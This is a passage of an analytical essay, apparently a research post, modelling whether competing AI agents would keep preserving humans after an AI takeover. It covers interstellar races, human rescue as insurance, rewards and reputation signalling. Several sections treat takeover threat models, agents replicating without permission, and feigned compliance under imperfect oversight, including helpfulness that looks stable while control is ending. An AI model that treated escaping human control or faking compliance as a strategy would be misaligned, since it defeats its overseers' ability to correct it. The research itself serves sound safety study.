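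Christiano points out in his comment on Soares's post that a few days' delay makes little difference to what AI systems as a group eventually obtain, but that in a war between them, the side that moves a few days faster may take a much larger share. He considers conflict between powerful AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Soares expects no long struggles over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly. If so, selection would have few competitors left to act on, and what happens to humans would depend on the winner's disposition.

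### Competition in space

As agents expand, preserving humans takes a smaller share of what they own, but expansion may also intensify competition. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) analyses colonists who spread from star to star. He assumes that their values vary or can change, that each colony acts independently, and that nobody can enforce property rights over unclaimed stars, so the first to arrive keeps them. A colony grows for a while and then launches seeds, which are small craft that can found new colonies. Most seeds perish on the way.

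Let G be the expected number of a colony's seeds that survive to the next stop. While G is above 1 at the frontier, some colonies can pull ahead by launching sooner or sending their seeds further, even though fewer seeds survive. Their descendants form the new frontier, and the process repeats until G falls to 1. Frontier colonies are then spreading as fast as they can sustain. If one diverted a share c of its seeds' resources to humans, it would leave only 1 − c successors on average. It could make up the loss by growing for longer before each launch, but it would then fall behind.

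In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) expects few colonists to remain far behind the frontier, and those few to be in a hurry to catch up. But he doesn't treat this as inevitable, because he thinks the mix of strategies among our descendants depends on how strongly they coordinate.

Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) raises a broader form of the worry, that unchecked evolution could keep producing complex and intelligent organisation while eliminating everything we value. AI could bring this about without interstellar travel. *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* discusses the concern that AIs might copy themselves so quickly that competition removes any value that doesn't help them multiply.

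A patient preserver could avoid most of the disadvantage by expanding exactly as its rivals do and spending nothing on its values until nothing is left to claim. Joe Carlsmith (2025) discusses this idea in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, using Christiano's name for it, the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that agents with good values have no inherent disadvantage, because they can copy whatever strategy works for others.

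During the race, such a preserver's only extra burden is carrying the instruction to be generous later. This instruction might add a billionth to the enormous store of technical and astronomical data that a self-copying probe needs. If this slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, it would be a hundredth of a light year behind after travelling ten billion light years, which is a smaller effect than chance differences in the spacing of stars would have.

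The race also has an end, because the universe is expanding and only galaxies within a few billion light years are reachable. A small disadvantage therefore has limited time to build up. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contrasts Hanson's many short hops with long-distance settlement, which takes few generations, so selection has less effect. Crossing five billion light years in hops of ten takes 500 million generations, which puts the limit on the disadvantage, 4.6/T, at about nine billionths. Hops of five million light years take 1,000 generations, and the limit is nearly half a per cent. These limits are only a rough guide, since selection at Hanson's frontier favours speed as well as numbers.

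Carlsmith doubts that agents with good values can always copy the winning strategy. He imagines "locusts", agents that value growth for its own sake. A locust that reaches a galaxy might burn all of it to travel 1 per cent faster to the next one. A preserver could do the same, but would then have nothing left to share. If every colonist wanted resources for some later purpose, they could all gain by agreeing to burn less. A locust would have no reason to agree, because it wants to burn resources.

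How much this matters depends partly on military technology. If defenders have a strong advantage in space, a preserver can stop racing and hold what it has, but if attackers have the advantage, it has to keep arming itself against locusts for as long as they exist. Carlsmith also notes that some agents may save resources by not caring whether their successors keep their values.

That saving could be significant, because a disposition that agents act on only later has to survive for a long time unused. Over 500 million generations, preservers would remain a majority only if fewer than about one copy in 730 million lost the instruction. Agents that copied themselves exactly would meet that limit, but agents that redesigned their successors might not.

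### Whether postponed help would reach people alive now

A patient preserver that copied its rivals in every respect would be no better for living people than an indifferent agent. If its rivals took the farmland, overheated the planet and blocked the Sun, it would do the same, and it would not start helping people until billions of years later. By then the people would be dead and Earth's habitat gone, so it would be too late to provide food and medicine or to spare the planet.

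An AI might record people's brain states and recreate the people after the race. In the discussion under his post, Soares accepts that an AI might store brain states, perhaps to sell them to aliens. But he would still call the destruction of everyone's body death, whatever happened to the records.

To protect people alive now, a preserver would have to defend Earth from the start and could postpone only the rest of its generosity. Carlsmith lists the need to protect frail biological humans as one way good values could be a competitive weakness. An agent that has to defend an inhabited planet can't use every strategy open to an agent with nothing to defend.

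This exception puts preservers at the greatest disadvantage at the beginning, when agents still depend on Earth and the people it is meant to protect are alive. If preservers start as a large majority, they may survive that period. With c at 5 per cent, preservers who start as 99 per cent of agents would stay above half for about 90 generations. That could be longer than agents depend on Earth if a generation took months, but would be unlikely to be if it took an hour.

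## When humans can repay the AI agents that help them

Agents that still depend on Earth need people to power, repair and fund them. People could therefore favour the agents that provide for them. Support that goes mainly to helpful agents might sustain their help, though dependence alone doesn't. Lo and Zhao work out how selective this support would have to be and what could undermine it.

Rescue is the most important form of human support in the model. Instances of one lineage share weights, software and infrastructure, so a single flaw, power failure or coordinated shutdown can disable all of them. If humans prefer to restore the instances that have helped them, providing for humans works as insurance. The lineage grows somewhat more slowly in normal generations but is more likely to be restored after a failure.

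### Why a lineage might hedge

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) shows the logic in its simplest form with a companion model, in which each copy of an agent must choose between completing a task and observing a rule of conduct. For example, an assistant might have to decide whether to send a document that it perhaps ought to withhold. The environment rewards the task in 80 per cent of generations and conduct in the other 20 per cent. In any generation the same choice is rewarded for every copy, and the copies must act before learning which choice that is. A copy that chooses the rewarded action leaves m copies, and any other copy leaves none.

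A copy that always does the task succeeds 80 per cent of the time, while one that does it with probability 0.8 succeeds only 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). But if every copy in a lineage always does the task, the lineage dies out in the first generation that rewards conduct, which on average is the fifth.

Suppose instead that a share q of the copies does the task. The lineage then grows by a factor of mq when the environment rewards the task and m(1 − q) when it rewards conduct. These factors compound over the generations, so the lineage that grows fastest in the long run is the one with the highest value of

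0.8 ln q + 0.2 ln(1 − q)

Long-run growth is highest at q = 0.8. With m = 2, a lineage that puts 80 per cent of its copies on the task grows by about 21 per cent per generation. One that puts 99 per cent on the task shrinks by about 21 per cent per generation, because each conduct generation nearly wipes it out. A gambler who stakes everything on the favourite in every race eventually goes broke for the same reason.

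All copies in such a lineage inherit the same policy, so each follows the rule some of the time. Selection therefore favours one lineage whose members sometimes preserve humans and sometimes do not, rather than a balance between preservers and non-preservers.

### Rescue after a shared failure

In Lo and Zhao's model, a failure hits a lineage with probability p in each generation. Humans restore a helpful instance with probability a, the targeting accuracy, and a self-directed one with probability 1 − a. R is the number of offspring an instance gains when humans restore it, and S is the number it would have after a failure without them. The average numbers of offspring are then as follows.

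| | After a shared failure | In a normal generation |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful instance | aR + S | m(1 − c) |
| Self-directed instance | (1 − a)R + S | m |

Let f be the share of a lineage's instances that help, and let k = S/R be its capacity to restore itself relative to human capacity. Apart from terms that are the same for every lineage, its long-run growth rate is

p ln[(1 − a) + k + f(2a − 1)] + (1 − p) ln(1 − cf)

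More helping raises the first term and lowers the second. If a is above one half, the growth rate is highest when

f = p/c − (1 − p)[(1 − a) + k] / (2a − 1)

with f held between 0 and 1. The ratio p/c compares the chance of a failure with the price of insuring against it. The rest of the formula subtracts the protection that a lineage gets without helping, either because humans rescue some self-directed instances by mistake or because the lineage can recover by itself.

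If failures occur in 2 per cent of generations and helping takes 10 per cent of an instance's resources, the formula gives these helping shares.

| Targeting accuracy a | k = 0 | k = 0.05 | k = 0.10 | k = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 20% | 15% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 95 per cent | 15% | 9% | 4% | 0 |
| 90 per cent | 8% | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| 85 per cent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even a lineage that can't restore itself gains from helping only if targeting accuracy exceeds about 85.5 per cent. With perfect targeting, helping still disappears once the lineage is about a fifth as good as humans at restoring instances (k ≈ 0.20).

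High accuracy is difficult because humans have to judge behaviour correctly and then act on that judgement. If they judge correctly 95 per cent of the time, and the institutions that restore instances follow the judgement 95 per cent of the time, a is only 90.5 per cent. The favoured helping share is then about 8.5 per cent. The people who restore instances may also care about something narrower than human welfare. Brennan and colleagues caution that selection reflects the judgements of whoever does the rewarding, which need not represent all humans equally. A data-centre operator might reliably restore the agents that serve its own customers, even if those agents neglect everyone else.

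A low c helps more here than it did without repayment, when it only slowed the preservers' decline. With perfect targeting and k = 0, selection favours help from every instance if c is no higher than p. Above that level, the lineage spends a share p of its resources on humans whatever c is, so halving c doubles the number of helpful instances but leaves total spending unchanged. (The ratio p/c also depends on what counts as a generation. If agents multiplied twice as often and still gave up c each time, p would halve, and so would the ratio.)

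Repayment is unlikely to make advanced agents spare Earth, although sparing it might take only 4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ of their resources. If it took that share, and p were still 2 per cent, human rescue would give them a reason to spare Earth only while k stayed below about 45 million. But agents that collected the Sun's whole output would have about 100 trillion times the power of all today's power stations. If the capacity to restore instances grew in proportion to power, k would be far above 45 million.

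### What the insurance rests on

The result requires failures that affect the whole lineage at once. If instances failed independently, a large lineage would lose a steady fraction of them and have no catastrophe to insure against, so selection would favour whichever behaviour had more offspring on average. In the example with perfect targeting, selection would then favour helping only if human restoration gave an instance about 4.9 times as many offspring as it would have in a normal generation. Similarly, in the companion model, the best share for the task rises from 80 to 88 per cent when the rewarded state is common to all copies only half the time, and to 97 per cent when it is common a tenth of the time.

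For a lineage to keep observing the rule, failures also have to be nearly fatal without human help. In the companion model, if copies that break the rule in a conduct generation keep 10 per cent of their offspring, the best share for the task is 89 per cent. If they keep 20 per cent, the best share is 100 per cent, and the lineage stops observing the rule. An AI lineage that stored its own backups and restarted from them would have a similar advantage, represented by a higher k in Lo and Zhao's model.

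Hedging also requires instances to choose independently, so that some help while others don't. Copies of one model may be too alike for this. Lo and Zhao consider the opposite case, where all of a lineage's instances take the same action in each generation. Mixing then gives no protection, and selection favours either full helping or none. With p at 2 per cent and c at 10 per cent, their condition favours full helping only if targeting accuracy is at least about 99.4 per cent, even when k is zero. With perfect targeting, k must be below about 0.006 instead of 0.20.

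Small lineages have a related problem. If each of ten instances helps with probability 0.2, there is an 11 per cent chance that none of them helps, which could end the lineage. The model avoids this by treating every lineage as indefinitely large.

If these assumptions hold, a lineage with the favoured share grows faster than one that never helps, however rare it is at first. Repayment by humans could therefore explain how helping spreads as well as how it persists. But nobody knows how strong the incentive is, because Lo and Zhao have no record of the kind of failure they describe and so can't estimate p.

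### Paying for help in normal times

Humans can also reward helpful agents when nothing has gone wrong, for example with data, hardware or capital. Let B be the reward, as a share of what an instance normally earns. Helpful instances receive it with probability a and self-directed ones with probability 1 − a, so helping brings in (2a − 1)B more on average. If

(2a − 1)B ≥ c

then helping costs nothing on balance in normal times and still improves an instance's chances after a failure. Selection favours help from every instance, whatever the values of p and k. The condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with targeting in place of relatedness.

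When c is 10 per cent, the reward B has to be about 11 per cent if targeting accuracy is 95 per cent, and 20 per cent if accuracy is 75 per cent. Smaller rewards also have an effect. With perfect targeting, k = 0 and p = 2 per cent, a reward of 5 per cent raises the favoured helping share from 20 to 40 per cent.

Full helping through rewards is more robust than insurance because it doesn't require shared failures or lineages that can't repair themselves, and it survives even if all instances act alike. But humans need enough resources to pay the rewards. If every instance helps, the average payment at the lowest sufficient reward is ac/(2a − 1), where a is accuracy and c is what the help costs the agent. This is about 6 per cent more than c when accuracy is 95 per cent, and 50 per cent more when it is 75 per cent. People who lived entirely on what agents gave them could keep paying only if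 the help was worth more to them than the resources agents gave up to provide it. The total payment also grows with the number of agents.

### How agents could stop needing rescue

Without rewards, the incentive to help lasts only while human restoration is valuable. Lo and Zhao first let lineages invest in restoring themselves, by keeping spare hardware or building repair systems, for example. Each unit of normal output that a lineage diverts to this purpose adds z units of restoration capacity after a failure. A unit spent on helping humans instead adds (2a − 1)R/c. Selection favours whichever gives more protection, so helping drops abruptly to zero once

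z > (2a − 1)R/c

In one example, p is 5 per cent, c is 10 per cent, a is 95 per cent and R is 1. About 45 per cent of instances help as long as z is below 9, and none help when it is above 9. Just after the switch, the lineage still spends about 4.5 per cent of its output on protection, but all of that protection is now for itself. Simulated populations followed the same pattern over 100,000 generations, which included 4,930 failures. Humans could delay the switch by restoring instances more effectively or judging them more accurately, but in the model they can't prevent it if self-repair keeps getting more efficient.

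The incentive can also disappear without any improvement in self-repair. Suppose humans must divide a fixed amount of restoration among N instances. As N grows, the amount each instance receives, R, falls and k rises in proportion to N. If k starts at 0.02, the favoured helping share under perfect targeting is about 18 per cent in the earlier example (p = 0.02, c = 0.10). A tenfold increase in the number of instances raises k to 0.20 and reduces the helping share to 0.4 per cent.

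Whether this dilution is permanent depends on whether AI agents can keep multiplying without human rescue. They can if

p ln S + (1 − p) ln m > 0

In that case N eventually rises above the level at which helping stops being worthwhile and stays above it. If the expression is negative, the population can't grow indefinitely, because failures keep cutting it back. Helping may then disappear during a long run of normal generations and return after a few failures. Lo and Zhao's simulations show both patterns.

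A software patch can repair a million instances as easily as ten. Dilution is a greater threat when rescue requires limited resources, such as people's time, replacement chips or electricity.

### How humans could stop rewarding help

Judging agents and directing support to the right ones takes effort, but people who make no effort may also benefit from the resulting help. Lo and Zhao divide humans into those who target their support and those who restore instances indiscriminately. Agents face the average accuracy of the two groups. In the earlier example with k = 0, selection favours any helping only if at least 71 per cent of people target their support, even if those people make no mistakes.

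If everyone benefits equally from helpful AI, people who target their repayment at the agents that help do worse than people who don't, because they put in effort and get the same benefit. Targeting then dies out, and helping disappears with it. Targeting can survive if the people who do it keep some of the benefit for themselves. Their private gain rises with the amount of helping, which rises with the number of people who target. This creates a critical mass, above which targeting spreads and below which it collapses. The critical mass falls as AI activity comes to matter more to human welfare, so targeting could still recover if AI becomes important before too many people have given it up.

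The model treats targeting as an inherited human trait that selection acts on over human generations of 25 to 30 years. This is a crude description of people, who could stop checking on AI agents within months if it seemed a waste of time. They could also solve the problem collectively, for example if a government paid for evaluation out of taxes or an insurer required it of everyone who wants cover. Lo and Zhao conclude that such institutions are necessary, but do not model them.

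### Why some help may not be enough

Even a stable helping share can be too low for humans to survive. In Lo and Zhao's equation for human growth, as AI grows without limit relative to humans, the human population eventually declines unless the helping share stays above some required level. If that level is 10 per cent, then in the earlier example targeting accuracy has to be above about 91.5 per cent when k is zero, compared with the 85.5 per cent needed to sustain any helping. With perfect targeting, k has to stay below 0.10 instead of 0.20. If the required level is 50 per cent, even perfect targeting and complete dependence are not enough, because together they support a share of only 20 per cent.

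Lo and Zhao tested 400,000 random combinations of values to see how often the favoured share would be high enough. They drew p from 0.1 to 5 per cent, c from 2 to 50 per cent, and the required share from 10 to 90 per cent, and assumed that lineages could not restore themselves. Selection favoured some helping in 7.9 per cent of the combinations and enough helping in 2.4 per cent. Adding rewards of 5 per cent of normal output raised the share of combinations with enough helping to 10.7 per cent, and rewards of 20 per cent raised it to 36.4 per cent. Because the ranges are illustrative, these figures aren't probabilities of human survival. When the ranges for failures, costs, targeting and the required share were all made more favourable, 99.7 per cent of combinations gave enough helping.

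The number of humans can also affect the incentive. If a larger population can restore more instances, k falls as the population grows, so agents help more and the population grows further. The same feedback can accelerate a decline. Lo and Zhao simulated this case with p at 10 per cent, c at 20 per cent, targeting accuracy at 98 per cent and a required share of 32 per cent. The helping share started below that level, but the human population grew anyway because AI was still scarce.

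In one run, five failures during the first human generation held back the AI population. This gave the human population time to grow, and by the fourth generation the helping share had passed 32 per cent. Another run began identically but had only one failure in that period. AI then became abundant before the helping share was high enough, human growth turned negative, and helping fell to zero. The helping share passed the required level within ten human generations in 52 per cent of 1,000 sequences of failures.

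This simulation lets AI agents adjust too quickly, because it moves the whole AI population to the favoured helping share at the start of each human generation. In separate simulations with fixed human support, selection took a median of between 12 and 45 human generations to bring a population close to that share. By then the race between human growth and AI growth could be over. A more realistic delay could help humans if agents started out more helpful than selection favours, and harm them if they started out less helpful. The 52 per cent figure therefore illustrates how much luck can matter, and is not an estimate of humanity's chances.

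Agents that depend entirely on human rescue can't drive humans to extinction in this model, even if they help too little. As the human population shrinks, people can restore fewer instances, so each failure cuts the AI population more deeply. The smaller AI population then does less harm, and human numbers recover. This protects the human population as a whole, but many people could die in each decline.

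### When human control ends

For now, humans have a more direct means of control than repayment, because they can decide which agents run at all. Suppose they cut the offspring of every self-directed instance by a share d. If their judgements are accurate and there are no shared failures, helping wins whenever d is greater than c. (When judgements are imperfect, harsh penalties can favour feigned compliance instead.)

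Human control might end because agents find ways to replicate without permission, or because people can no longer manage without AI. Lo and Zhao treat human independence as another form of insurance, which protects people when AI systems fail but makes them less productive otherwise. If independence reduces human growth by 30 per cent and such failures occur in 3 per cent of human generations, selection favours independence in only 10 per cent of people. By making independence rarer, reliable AI could gradually weaken the human control that keeps it helpful.

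After control ends, selection moves the share of helpful agents towards the level that the remaining human support favours. If humans no longer distinguish helpful agents from others, that level is zero, and helpful agents decline as they would without repayment. If c is 5 per cent and there are 50 AI generations per human generation, the ratio of helpful to self-directed agents falls to about 8 per cent of its starting value in one human generation.

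The decline can be much slower if humans keep preferentially rescuing helpful agents. Lo and Zhao simulated three such cases, with 50 AI generations in each human generation. The average helping share stayed at 87 per cent or higher during the first human generation after control ended, although selection would eventually bring it down to 48, 38 or 20 per cent. The lowest of these is less than the one-third share that humans needed to survive. People measuring agents' behaviour during that first human generation would have seen no sign of the later decline.

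Human control could have a longer effect if it removed every self-directed lineage before control ended. Selection acts only on types that exist, so the population would settle at the least helpful type still present until a revision produced a less helpful one. Humans also do better if they establish selective support before they lose control, because helpful lineages would otherwise have to recover from any losses in the meantime.

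Retraining can have a similar effect to the loss of control, even if the agent faces no competitors. Brennan and colleagues consider an agent that has learned from humans never to do a task in a certain situation, and then enters a test environment where an automatic scorer checks only whether it completed the task. If the agent gives all its experience equal weight, reversing its behaviour takes as many contrary lessons as establishing it did, but the first violation comes much sooner. After 1,000 lessons from humans, the agent will probably break the rule at least once within the first 37 contrary lessons, though it needs about 1,000 before it breaks the rule more often than not.

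An agent that gives more weight to recent experience loses the rule faster. If it moves a tenth of the way towards each new result, its behaviour reverses within seven contrary lessons, however many lessons came before. In experiments, small neural networks that kept training on their whole history broke the rule with a probability of 0.12 after about 21 contrary lessons per situation. Networks that trained only on the newest observation broke it with a probability above 0.97 after 3.5 lessons per situation.

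The figures for equal weighting also apply to selection without learning. Suppose a population contains many lineages, each with a fixed probability of doing the task, and these probabilities are initially spread evenly between 0 and 1. As the lineages that earn rewards multiply, the population's average behaviour changes exactly as the learning agent's does. Brennan and colleagues have not tested whether language models behave this way, but they propose training one first on human judgements and then on task completion alone, and repeating the experiment in the opposite order.

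## Treatment of humans as a signal of trustworthiness to other AI agents

If humans could no longer reward agents for helping them, other AI agents might do so instead. Agents will often have to trust one another, for example when one supplies computing power before the other pays for it. An agent that has always kept its word to powerful partners may have done so only because they could retaliate. Its treatment of people who can neither return help nor resist harm may be better evidence of its trustworthiness, because it shows how the agent behaves when it can safely exploit others. If agents therefore preferred partners that treated humans well, human-preserving agents could recover what they gave up by helping humans.

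### How a reputation repays help

In indirect reciprocity, an individual helps someone and a third party returns the favour. Nowak and Sigmund (1998) modelled this in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* as a game between random pairs of players who almost never meet twice. One player in each pair can help the other, losing less than the other gains. That player's image score rises by one for helping and falls by one for refusing. Players called discriminators help only those whose score is high enough.

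Among discriminators, a player that never helps saves the cost every time, but it loses the benefit whenever a potential helper knows its score. Let q be the probability that the helper knows. Helping can be stable only if

q > cost of helping / benefit of being helped

Suppose helping lowers the helper's payoff by 0.1 and raises the recipient's by 1, so q must exceed 10 per cent. Players must also live through enough rounds for a bad reputation to affect how others treat them. In a simplified version of the model, an average of just over 1.2 rounds is enough if everyone knows every score. The average must exceed 3 rounds if q is 20 per cent, and 21 if q is 11 per cent. With an average of ten rounds per generation, discriminators replace players who never help only if they start above 12 per cent of the population when all scores are public, or above 61 per cent when q is 20 per cent.

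Reputation sustains helping less well in large groups if few players see each act. In simulations where about ten players observed each interaction, helpful strategies averaged 90 per cent of a population of 20, 47 per cent of a population of 50 and 18 per cent of a population of 100. AI agents may number in the millions, but they can copy records easily, so the chance that one agent knows another's record need not fall as their numbers grow.

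They could also gossip. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied self-interested language-model agents that publicly commented on how others had treated them. They proved that gossip can keep agents helping each other if the game has no known end and the agents care enough about the future. With the numbers above, agents must value the next round at least a tenth as much as the present one. Universal refusal to help is also stable, because gossip has no effect if everyone ignores it. In tests with eight language models, gossip increased cooperation, and agents gradually shut out persistent defectors. Experiments in *SODE* (2026) also found that language models cooperate more with partners who have a good reputation.

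### Whether help to humans would count

In all these games, players improve their reputation by helping other players. Humans would not be players in an economy of AI agents, so a preserver might have the same score as a non-preserver and be poorer by c. For reputation to sustain preservers, agents have to count help to humans when they judge one another. If they do, and V is what an agent gains per generation from being trusted, preserving humans pays when

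qV > c

With c at 0.1 and q at one half, trust has to be worth more than 20 per cent of an agent's normal resources.

People take some account of how outsiders treat one another. Tateishi and Imada (2026), in *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, grouped 604 Japanese participants by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Participants then rated players who had given money to someone or kept it. On a 100-point scale, they rated players about 4 points lower when both giver and recipient belonged to the other group. This penalty is small, but the outsiders were playing the same game and could have been useful partners. Humans who had nothing to offer AI agents would be further outside the group.

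The rule for judging help may also depend on whether the recipient deserves it. Discriminators in Nowak and Sigmund's model lower their own scores when they refuse to help a defector, and theorists have proposed norms that excuse such refusals. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) compares four norms. Under all four, helping someone in good standing is good and refusing is bad. The norms differ in how they judge helping or refusing someone in bad standing, and they produce different amounts of cooperation when everyone shares the same information.

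| Norm | Cooperation in the model | Helping someone in bad standing | Refusing to help them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | 96% | Bad | Good |
| Simple standing | 75% | Good | Good |
| Image scoring | 51% | Good | Bad |
| Shunning | 24% | Bad | Bad |

If AI agents regard humans as freeloaders, image scoring is the only one of the four norms that rewards helping them. Stern judging, which produces the most cooperation among the agents, would penalise it. Humans would do better if agents assumed they were in good standing, as Nowak and Sigmund's discriminators do with players they know nothing about, because all four norms reward helping recipients in good standing.

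Pires and colleagues also gave 21 language models 43,200 descriptions of people helping or refusing to help one another. Nearly all the models agreed about recipients in good standing. For recipients in bad standing, most models' judgments fell between image scoring and simple standing, and newer models were generally closer to simple standing. If agents judged one another's treatment of humans the same way, this trend would make it easier to neglect humans with bad reputations. But the descriptions concerned only people, so the models might apply a different norm to AI agents.

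News of the help also has to reach other agents. In Zhu and colleagues' system, the recipient reports what happened. If the recipient is human, agents have to believe that person's report or observe the treatment themselves.

### When protection separates trustworthy agents from cheats

Rewarding good treatment of humans makes it weaker evidence of trustworthiness. An agent that knows its peers are watching can no longer exploit humans safely, so it may treat humans well only to earn the reward. Zhu and colleagues found that language models trained to reason at length cooperated when reputation made it worthwhile and otherwise tended not to.

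Good treatment of humans can still be informative if untrustworthy agents would lose too much by imitating it. The economist Michael Spence argued in 1973 that education could identify able workers even if it taught them nothing, provided that less able people found it harder. The biologist Amotz Zahavi made a similar argument in 1975 about traits such as the peacock's tail, and Alan Grafen formalised it mathematically in 1990. Bergstrom and Lachmann's *Signalling Among Relatives. I. When is signalling too costly?* summarises Zahavi's principle that signals can be honest if sending them is a greater burden for less desirable signallers.

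Protecting humans can separate trustworthy agents from untrustworthy ones only if being trusted is worth more than the resources spent on protection to trustworthy agents, and less than that to untrustworthy ones. Suppose other agents will trade only with an agent that has already spent 0.1 of a generation's resources on protecting people. Each honest deal then earns that agent 0.02. Cheating on a deal earns it 0.06, but other agents find out and never trade with it again. Some agents can expect ten deals before they are replaced and others only two, though none knows which deal will be its last. Honesty earns the long-lived agents 0.2, so they keep their word. It would earn the short-lived ones only 0.04, so they would cheat for 0.06. That is less than the 0.1 they would first have to spend on protecting people, so only the long-lived agents gain from doing it.

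| | Protects people, then trades | Does neither |
|---|---|---|
| Long-lived, honest agent | 1 − 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.10 | 1 |
| Short-lived agent that cheats | 1 − 0.1 + 0.06 = 0.96 | 1 |

When protecting people requires an agent to give up between 0.06 and 0.2, only honest agents gain by doing it, so partners can rely on it as a signal. Above that range no agent protects people, and below it cheats do so too. Sparing Earth by sacrificing less than a billionth of an agent's resources would therefore not distinguish honest agents from cheats. Agents would also have to protect people for some time before others trusted them. If they could instead give up 0.01 with each deal, a cheat would do so once, gain 0.06 and leave.

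The cost of protection can easily fall outside this range. If a cheat can deceive two partners before other agents find out, it earns 0.12, and a protection cost of 0.1 no longer keeps it out. Rewards from humans have a similar effect. If people paid every protector 0.05, protection would have a net cost of only 0.05, and cheats would find it worth imitating. Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, report a similar effect among people. When third parties were paid to punish selfishness, the people they punished contributed less to others. Alam and Rai attribute this to the payment obscuring the punishers' motives. The benefits of repayment by humans and reputation among agents therefore do not simply add together, although humans would still receive the help they paid for.

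### Why the cost would differ

An agent that cares about humans may give up resources to protect them more willingly than an indifferent agent would, but it loses just as many potential copies, so caring does not make protection less of a disadvantage under selection. In the example, both kinds of agent give up the same amount, and the difference comes from how much each can gain once others trust it.

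Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*, give two reasons why the net cost might also differ. They consider people who pay to punish someone for mistreating a stranger. The conditions that make trustworthiness beneficial, such as repeated dealings or institutions that reward cooperation, may also reward people for deterring harm to others. Trustworthy people also attract more partners, who can protect them from retaliation. Both reasons could apply to an AI agent that protects humans from attackers. The second applies less to providing food or medicine, which need not provoke anyone.

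The signal can work even if some exploitative agents send it. *Dishonesty and the handicap principle* argues that biological signals need only be honest on average, and Jordan and colleagues' model shows what this requires. Suppose a partner can deal with 100 trustworthy agents and 100 exploitative ones, gaining 1 from each trustworthy agent and losing 2 to each exploitative one. If protecting humans is worthwhile for 40 of the trustworthy agents and 10 of the exploitative ones, dealing with all the protectors gains 40 and loses 20, a net gain of 20. Dealing with everyone else gains 60 and loses 180, a net loss of 120. Partners should therefore deal only with the protectors, although a fifth of them are exploitative and most trustworthy agents don't protect anyone.

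### Experiments with people

Jordan and colleagues tested their model with about 1,200 pairs of people recruited online. In each pair, one person, the Signaller, first played a game with strangers. Depending on the condition, the Signaller could share money with a stranger, pay to punish someone who had refused to share, or do each in separate rounds. The other, the Chooser, then considered this behaviour when deciding how much money to send the Signaller. The experimenters tripled the money, and the Signaller decided how much to return.

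| Act | Was the other act possible? | Signallers who did it | Extra sent to them | Extra they returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing | No | 41% | 16 points | 8 points |
| Punishing | Yes | 30% | 4 points | None |
| Helping | No | 81% | 39 points | 25 points |
| Helping | Yes | 82% | 37 points | 22 points |

The last two columns show the difference, in percentage points, between people who did the act and people who did not. Choosers trusted punishers more than non-punishers, and punishers were in fact more trustworthy. But punishing lost nearly all its value as a signal once people could also help, because helping better predicted how someone would behave. In *Why we don't always punish*, people likewise tended to prefer partners who had compensated a victim over those who had punished the offender.

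These results suggest that AI agents would signal trustworthiness better by providing for humans than by attacking those who harm them. The comparison is loose, however, because the strangers in the experiment were people like the players. The experiment also relied on habits that participants brought with them and did not vary how much they gained by being trustworthy. It therefore shows that helping strangers predicts trustworthiness in people, but not that selection would produce the same link in AI agents.

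People may also try to appear more generous than their rivals. The biologist Gilbert Roberts called this competitive altruism in 1998. *Biological trade and markets* describes his idea as individuals competing to be the best good Samaritan available. *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game* describes an experiment by Barclay and Willer in which two people could each contribute up to 10 dollars to a shared pot, and a third person was then paired with one of them. The two gave more when the third person could choose between them.

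Among AI agents, competition of this kind could raise spending on humans well above the minimum needed to deter cheats. In the trading example, spending could rise from just over 0.06 to almost 0.2, leaving honest agents with hardly any of their gains from trade. But competition doesn't always have this effect. In *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners*, people spent more on helping and punishing when someone was watching, but competition to be chosen did not raise their spending further.

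### Separate rules and apparent waste

An agent could exploit humans and still be honest with other AI agents, just as a person who takes advantage of a machine may still be a reliable friend. LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* describes nine experiments with nearly 2,000 participants, in which people expected artificial agents to be as cooperative as humans but exploited them more than they exploited humans.

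The signal requires a fairly strong correlation between protecting humans and being trustworthy, but not one rule for everyone. In the example with 200 agents, protection has to be more than twice as common among trustworthy agents as among exploitative ones. If 15 trustworthy agents and 10 exploitative agents protect humans, partners who treat protection as a sign of trustworthiness gain 15 and lose 20.

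An agent's treatment of humans is more likely to predict its treatment of other agents if the agent follows general rules without working out when an exception would benefit it. *Uncalculating Cooperation Is Used to Signal Trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) presents evidence that one reason people cooperate without weighing what they could lose is to appear trustworthy. *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers* (Engeler and Raihani, 2024) found that people who helped without checking what they would lose were more trustworthy, although the evidence that observers trusted them more was mixed. An AI agent trained never to exploit anyone weaker could likewise treat humans and other agents consistently. If an agent looked after humans because of a separate instruction, its treatment of them would be much weaker evidence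 of how it treats its partners. Agents would also have less need to infer anything from how others treat humans if they could inspect one another's instructions.

Partners might also see generosity to humans as wasteful. An agent that gives away a tenth of its resources has less to trade and may seem to manage its resources badly. *Multiple Reputations* describes research on human reputation that distinguishes willingness to benefit others from the ability to do so, and a good partner needs both.

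The best reply is that a small loss of ability can be worth accepting in return for honesty. Suppose a protector's deals are worth 10 per cent less to its partners, so a trustworthy protector brings a gain of 0.9, while an exploitative one still causes a loss of 2. Partners who deal with all 50 protectors, 40 of them trustworthy, gain 36 and lose 20, for a net gain of 16. Zahavi's argument also implies that an agent able to thrive despite such a burden must be capable. But this reply works only where partners have to rely on trust. If they can hold payment until delivery or enforce a contract, cheats are no threat and partners will choose the cheapest supplier, whatever it does for humans.

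### Why humans in particular

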